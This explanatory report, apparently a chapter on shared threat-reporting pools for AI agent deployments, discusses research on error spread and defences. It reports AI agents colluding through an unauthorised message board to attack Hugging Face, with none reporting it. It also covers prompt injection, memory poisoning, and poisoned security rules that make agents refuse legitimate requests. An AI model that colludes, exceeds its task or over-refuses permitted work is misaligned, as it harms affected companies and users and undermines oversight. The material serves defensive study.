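The table counts a deployment as either safe or compromised. When agents use each other's outputs, a small change to one of them can spread as slightly wrong answers that no detector would flag. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this spread in *HARP*.

Rahman and colleagues built a simulated financial service with seven specialised agents, including ones for fraud detection, risk assessment and customer service. A fixed program used their reports to make the final decision. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. In each of 12 scenarios, the system handled 100 requests, half of which triggered an attack. The researchers ran every request twice from the same starting state, once with the attack and once without, and scored how much each agent's output changed. **Harm amplification** is the total change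 across all agents divided by the change at the attacked ones. A value of 1 means the damage did not spread.

| Attack, with no defence | Attacks that succeeded | Change at attacked agents | Change across all agents | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.9 |
| Several agents working together | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted shared information | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.6 |
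| Delayed or recurring attack | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.5 |

Each unit of change at a single compromised agent was accompanied by nearly three more units of change elsewhere. Lowering a risk rating was especially effective, succeeding in 88% of attempts, because later agents treated the rating as evidence. A pool that gives great weight to one respected deployment could be vulnerable in the same way.

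Corrupting the shared information changed the whole system more than compromising one agent did, and succeeded more often, even though its amplification ratio was lower. The ratio is lower partly because the attack directly affects several agents, which makes the denominator larger. Tracking only amplification would therefore underestimate the danger of corrupted shared information.

The most effective defence used another model to compare each agent's answer with its assigned task and the records of its tool use. It reduced the success of attacks through shared information from 71% to 4.7%, but the share of legitimate requests that the system handled properly fell from 97% to 67%. The defence did less well against a single compromised agent, where 25% of attacks still succeeded. Rahman and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and a system with newer models might spread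 errors differently.

Harmful conduct can also spread without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work separately. Some began to communicate through an unauthorised message board, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident on site at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents were on the board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

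Some agents had correctly judged that the attack was wrong. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent recognised the attack as outside its task but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. A handful considered telling OpenAI, but none did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, the company listed agents "adopting goals from one another" among the causes. The board had become a kind of shared verdict that the attack was acceptable. That verdict had formed much as a cascade does, with each agent treating the others' conduct as evidence.

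Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can be unsafe even when its members would behave acceptably alone. Anderson also argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies are likely to follow. But Anderson cautions against reading too much into the incident, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and the board may have encouraged them more than it changed them. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. One study that Anderson cites found that this kind of spread is currently easy to prevent.

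The incident is still a good reason to let any agent refuse without its peers' permission, and never to treat other agents' approval as authorisation. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. That should help, but Kohli's judges from seven families made many of the same mistakes, so a monitor from another company isn't necessarily independent.

### Conditions that favour local or shared judgment

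| Condition | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer depends on the site | The deployment, with a second reviewer if others could suffer | Other sites' reports do not show who is asking or what they have permission to do |
| One permission would release the harm to everyone | The pool, or the deployment with a second approval | Twenty deployments with a 5% miss rate have a 64% chance of at least one wrong permission |
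| One refusal would block everyone | The pool | Single false alarms would block 64% of harmless packages |
| Harm stays local, and losses simply add up | The pool, if it makes fewer errors | Expected failures fall from 1 to 0.4 |
| Harm stays local, but losing everyone at once would be disastrous | Each deployment, using a different detector | One shared error can disable all of them |
| All deployments use the same detector | The pool, if it has other evidence | The local verdicts will fail together anyway |
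| Joining is cheap, or a few companies supply most reports | The deployment, with a second approval for leniency | Someone could buy or control the shared verdict |
| An attacker may control the deployment's accounts or records | The pool | The local verdict may be the attacker's |
| Agents can see what other agents are doing | Each agent for refusals, and someone outside the group for permissions | Agents may treat their peers' conduct as permission |
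| The pool has blocked an urgent security update | The deployment, with a second approval | A false alarm would keep a known flaw open |

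## How to settle a conflict: checking, escalating and reversing

A rule of authority determines who decides when the local and shared verdicts disagree, but it doesn't determine which verdict is right. An operator can usually find out more before anyone has to decide. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Hold the action if waiting is cheap. Suppose a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false block, and a day's wait costs a tenth as much as a false block. If the harm would otherwise happen that day, holding is worthwhile whenever its probability exceeds about 0.1%. If waiting is dangerous, as with an urgent security update, go to step 5 and check afterwards.
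2. Decide whether the question is network-wide or site-specific. If it is site-specific, check permissions and local rules, treat the shared verdict as background, and go to step 5.
3. Ask for the evidence behind the shared verdict: what each contributor observed, in which file, with which detector, and under what definition of harm. If the pool cannot name its sources, give the whole count the weight of one report.
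4. Check that evidence locally, by repeating the test if there is one.
5. Decide under the agreed rule of authority, with a second approval if the rule requires one.
6. Record both verdicts and the reasons for the decision before the outcome is known.
7. Report what the check found, including the evidence.
8. Correct the pool by confirming, narrowing or withdrawing the shared verdict, and notify every deployment that relied on it.

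Steps 3 and 4 deserve the most effort, because a receiver that can test a report does not have to trust whoever sent it.

### Alerts that carry their own proof

Networks count reports because receivers usually can't tell which are true. If a receiver can test each report, one true report is enough, even when the other 18 contributors are lying.

Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, made this idea attractive twenty years ago. One called Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for people to respond. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) presents a system in which machines warn each other automatically without trusting each other.

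A warning in this system is a **self-certifying alert**. It names a vulnerable program, contains the network messages that let an attacker take control of it, and marks where in those messages the attacker puts the address of the code to run. The receiving machine keeps a copy of the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The machine puts the address of a harmless function in the marked place and sends the messages to the copy. If the function runs, an attacker could have run other code the same way, so the program is vulnerable whether or not the alert's sender is honest.

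The machine then traces how the messages took control and builds its own filter to block other messages that would do the same, so it never has to install a filter that someone else wrote.

Costa and colleagues tested a prototype on three real worms. Checking an alert took 10 to 75 milliseconds, and keeping the sandbox ready used less than 1% of the processor. They also simulated outbreaks in a network of 500,000 machines. With detectors on one in a thousand of the susceptible machines, each worm infected less than 5% of the vulnerable ones, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. Machines pass on only alerts that they have verified, so fake ones do not spread.

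Protection weakened when a check took one second, when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, or when 10,000 machines were infected at the start. Tests of AI agents may take minutes, so they would be worse at containing a fast-spreading attack.

A check can also miss a real attack, such as one that depends on the exact timing of events inside the program. Some flaws appear only in certain configurations, so each machine has to test the configuration it uses. Local testing suits a network whose deployments differ. If a package attacks only machines that hold patient records, the hospital's alert would reproduce at another hospital but not at the school, and both results would be correct for their own sites.

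### Which harms allow a test

A deployment can test a suspicious package by running it in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and watching whether it sends them out. It should first compare the file's fingerprint with the one in the report, since a liar could attach a genuine recording to the wrong file. It can test a reported software flaw in a similar way if the report includes a working exploit.

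Jailbreaks are harder to check because a language model's answers vary. If a prompt succeeds 30% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. The receiver must also agree that the answer is harmful. This is easier when the test has a clear target, such as getting the model to reveal a secret phrase the tester planted.

Replaying a case cannot show what someone who asks for a password-guessing script intends, or whether it is acceptable for a package to send file names to its maker. A report should therefore separate the facts that others can check from the judgment that each site makes for itself.

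Tests are also much better at proving harm than safety. If the package sends out the fake passwords, it is malicious. If it doesn't, it may still contain hostile code that is waiting for a certain date or has detected the sandbox. One tested report can therefore justify a block, but a "safe" verdict still depends on probabilities.

Sharing a proof can be dangerous because the proof contains the attack. That matters little once a worm is already spreading, but a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw would help any attacker who had joined the pool. The pool could let only a few well-protected sites test such proofs, though everyone else would then have to trust those sites' results.

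### Learning from corrupted feedback

Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, studies how much checking helps a group that learns together. In each of T rounds, each of N learners picks one of K options and observes how well it worked. The learners could be deployments choosing among several detectors. An adversary can alter the observations by a total of Γ. The group's loss is how far its results fall short of what it would have achieved by always picking the best option.

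Leaving out constants and logarithms, Shi proves these upper limits on the loss:

if learners share raw observations: √(KNT) + NΓ

if they share running totals: √(KNT) + Γ

When 20 learners share raw observations, the part due to corruption is up to 20 times as large. Sharing only recommendations also avoids this multiplication, but has some drawback in coordination. Shi's simulations with 5, 10 and 20 learners show the same pattern.

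The twentyfold figure is an upper limit, however, and may be avoidable. Shi offers a proof that it is unavoidable, but the adversary in that proof appears to exceed its budget when there are many learners. Learners who each receive every observation once also compute the same averages as learners who share totals. The extra loss seems to come from the wider margin of error that Shi's method gives to learners who share raw observations. The safer lesson for a pool is to count each observation once, however many deployments hold a copy.

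Shi's result on verification is more useful. If the adversary can alter nearly everything, no method can learn reliably from unchecked feedback. Shi therefore lets the learners obtain a limited number of clean observations through checks. They use only these observations to compute a *certificate* for each option, a range that very probably contains the option's true quality. They can discard an option once its whole range lies below another's. With enough checks, every learner settles on the best option, and the loss no longer depends on Γ. The number of checks needed grows with the number of options and with the inverse square of the quality gap between the best two, so halving the gap quadruples the checks needed.

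A pool with few staff to check reports should likewise share the results of checks, and should expect close decisions to need the most checks. But Shi assumes that the learners are honest, checks are never wrong and the same option is best for everyone. A lying deployment could invent a certificate unless others could repeat the check, as they can with a self-certifying alert.

### Weighting contributors by their record

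When receivers can't test a report, they may want to give more weight to contributors who have been right before. A common score is

(1 + times right) / (2 + times right + times wrong)

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines this score with a measure of which contributors trust each other. Johnson simulated 100 agents voting on entries for a shared knowledge base. When only 25 were honest, 80.7% of accepted entries were good. That figure fell to 73.8% without reputation weights, and to 72.1% without hiding votes until everyone had voted. The agents were simple programs with fixed habits, so real models could behave differently.

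A contributor can exploit this kind of score by building up a good record and then lying once. After 100 correct reports its score is 99%, and one lie lowers that only to 98%. In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested trust scores for agents that write to a shared memory. One simulated agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing false content. After another 100 operations, its trust score had fallen from 0.90 to 0.25, below the default blocking threshold of 0.3. Blocking the agent then would stop a long campaign, but an attacker with a malicious package may need only one false "safe" report.

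An attacker can also start again under new names. Johnson gives newcomers very little weight but acknowledges that creating an agent costs almost nothing. If a newcomer has a twentieth of the weight of an established deployment, 400 newcomers together have as much weight as all 20 established deployments. *Vigilante* required every machine to hold a certificate from a trusted authority, and a pool could similarly tie each membership to a verified organisation.

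Reputation scores can also penalise honest specialists, because Johnson's score falls when a contributor votes against the final decision. Suppose the hospital agrees with the majority 30 times and correctly disagrees 10 times. Its score is 74%, while a deployment that copies the majority all 40 times scores 98%. Johnson concedes that the argument for the scheme is circular, because honest contributors gain weight only if they already hold most of it. To protect dissenters, the protocol rewards anyone whose challenge gets an entry withdrawn and penalises those who approved the entry. A pool could go further by scoring contributors only on cases that a later test has settled, with a separate score for each kind of question.

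Even an honest contributor can pass on bad material. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), attacks that disguised the source of content beat a trust-score defence 68% of the time. Tracking the content's origin resisted false corroboration but failed when an agent summarised it. Pools should therefore keep the original report attached to any summary.

### When a defensive rule does the damage

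A correct report of an attack can still produce a bad rule. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence that writes new security rules after it observes an attack. They gave an agent a message containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The agent obeyed, and the defence correctly identified this as an attack. But it often wrote a rule against membership changes in general, when the problem was that the instruction came from an untrusted message.

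Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Afterwards it completed 18 (36%), and in a second set of runs it completed 52%. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. The defence blocked all 60 further attempts at the original attack, so anyone who measured only blocked attacks would have thought the rule a success.

The same thing happened without an attacker when the defence mistook legitimate but sensitive actions for harmful ones. The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and three current models that Noor and Jiang tested did not obey it.

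Noor and Jiang tested one agent's memory, so the size of the effect in a network is unknown. But many systems let agents write to a common store that other agents read, as *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one compromised agent can spread malicious knowledge this way. If 20 deployments installed the rule against membership changes, all 20 could start refusing legitimate requests.

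It helps to test how broad a rule is before saving it. Noor and Jiang had a model write eight legitimate requests similar to the attack, then checked whether the new rule would block them. They also checked whether the rule depended on who made the request. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 passed, 9 passed after rewriting, and 1 remained too broad. These checks substantially reduced wrongful refusals without letting the attack through.

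*Membrane* (2026) stores a similar harmless case beside each harmful one. On two public tests, this cut false refusals by more than 40%, while the share of harmful requests blocked stayed at about 90%. However, according to Noor and Jiang's account of the paper's results, a 20% poisoning rate raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%, though it raised successful attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

### Release, expiry, appeal and withdrawal

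In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose giving every shared defensive rule a version number, an expiry date and a signature showing who issued it. A rule could be released only if it blocked less than a set share of harmless actions, typically 1% to 5%. They have not yet tested the design. A signature doesn't show that a rule is correct. Even a 1% limit per rule is generous, because 50 rules that each independently blocked a random 1% of harmless actions would together block about 40%. The pool therefore needs a limit for all its rules combined.

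A *staged release* tries a rule at a few deployments first, ideally in a mode that only records what the rule would have blocked. If the rule would wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, a trial with 300 harmless requests has a 95% chance of revealing at least one such mistake. The trial should include the deployments where the rule is most likely to cause problems, since a rule against membership changes, for example, would appear to make no mistakes at a deployment where membership never changes.

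Staging delays protection elsewhere, but a self-certifying alert can go to everyone at once, since each receiver tests it before acting.

The expiry date of each entry on the list should depend on the evidence behind it. The fingerprint of a proven malicious file can stay on the list indefinitely, because any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A rule about a web address or a phrase should lapse unless somebody repeats the test, because addresses change hands and harmless users adopt the same phrases. The retest should come before the expiry date, because otherwise attackers can wait for the rule to lapse.

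Appeals need reviewers who did not make the original decision. In Johnson's protocol, a trusted contributor can dispute an accepted entry, and a new panel, larger than the original minimum, then decides. Every stage has a time limit. In urgent cases, a moderator can hide an entry before the full review. Johnson also limits how many times an entry can be disputed. Once an entry reaches that limit, it stays as it is until an administrator steps in. An attacker might exploit this by filing weak disputes until a false verdict is frozen, and the simulation did not test the limit. The protocol also requires stronger support for removing an entry than for accepting it. This would keep false alarms in a pool of warnings, though it may suit an encyclopedia.

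When the pool withdraws a verdict, it must also withdraw every rule derived from that verdict, and somebody has to check that it has. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines a central registry that controls which AI agents may contact each other. An attacker who compromises the registry can make it silently discard an owner's request to revoke a rogue agent. A compromised pool could ignore withdrawals in the same way.

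Laws and colleagues compared several ways to protect the registry against tampering. The safest was to run it on many machines with a protocol that tolerates Byzantine ones, but this left it with about 1% of its normal capacity for the most common requests. Monitoring its logs preserved about 95%, and having a few agents send test requests preserved about 85%, but these two methods only detect tampering and don't prevent it. A pool probably changes its verdicts far less often than deployments look them up, so it could use the slow protocol for changes and test requests for lookups.

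### A package with twelve reports against it

For eight months, the software firm has used a package that compresses log files. The pool now labels the package malicious, based on reports from 12 of the 20 deployments. The firm's own detector finds nothing. The other seven deployments have never encountered the package, so their lack of reports is not evidence.

*Hold.* The firm stops new installations and updates, and disconnects the running copies from the internet. The package can still compress logs, so this causes little disruption.

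*Classify.* Whether the file steals data is a network-wide question. The firm compares fingerprints and confirms that everyone has the same version.

*Ask for evidence.* Eleven of the twelve reports came from one vendor's scanner, which matched the same rule each time. The twelfth came from the school, whose detector recorded the package contacting an outside address. The firm should therefore count the reports as two observations, which multiply the odds of harm by 256 rather than the roughly 280 trillion that twelve independent alerts would give. The firm's own detector raised no alert, which divides the odds by 4.75. With a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of harm is now about 5%. That is still above the firm's 1% threshold, so the hold stays. If the twelfth report had come from the same scanner, the probability would have been about 0.3%.

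Eight months without trouble is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because hostile code may be dormant and a detector that can't recognise an attack will keep missing it.

*Check.* The firm finds that the scanner's rule matches compression code from a public library, which appears in both the package and a known piece of malware. That explains eleven reports. The firm then runs the package in a sandbox with fake passwords and the clock set forward several months. The package contacts the address that the school recorded, but only to get the latest version number from its maker. Neither observation now points to theft, and the probability of harm falls to about 0.02%. If a fake password had left the sandbox, the firm would have removed the package at once, regardless of the number of reports.

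*Decide.* The firm still needs a reviewer under the second-approval rule. A reviewer at the security-testing company, which uses a different scanner, repeats the sandbox run and agrees, so the firm lifts the hold.

The firm records the shared verdict and the two sources behind it, along with its own verdict, the tests and the reviewer's name. If the package later proves malicious, investigators can see what the tests missed.

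*Report.* The firm sends the pool the fingerprint, the sandbox settings and the recordings so that others can repeat the test. If it sent only the verdict "safe", that would count as just one more vote against twelve.

To correct the verdict, the pool marks it as disputed and appoints a panel that excludes the original twelve reporters. The panel repeats the test and replaces "malicious" with a factual note that the package contacts its maker. The hospital, which forbids outside connections, can keep blocking the package. The vendor narrows its rule, and the pool rechecks every other verdict that relied on the rule. If the pool keeps reputation scores, it should count one mistake against the scanner, not eleven against the deployments that ran it.

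### Signs that the process is failing

A pool that never withdraws a verdict is probably not finding its mistakes. If it judges 1,000 harmless packages a year and wrongly condemns 2% of them, it should withdraw about 20 verdicts a year. If it withdraws none, operators probably have no way to appeal or have given up trying.

Overrides that nobody reviews are just as worrying, because either the local operator or the pool may have been wrong. Someone outside the team that made them should regularly check a random sample against what happened later. Warning signs include one reviewer who approves every request and a deployment that overrides the pool only near deadlines. A deployment that never overrides the pool may have stopped forming its own verdicts.

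Other failures show up in the records. Holds may keep ending only because time ran out. Verdicts may come with a count of reports but no sources, or rules may be renewed without a new test. If reports of near misses stop after the pool introduces penalties, contributors may have learned not to report them.

Operators can also test the process directly. With the members' agreement, the pool can label a harmless file malicious, then measure how long it takes someone to challenge the label and how long the withdrawal takes to reach all 20 deployments.
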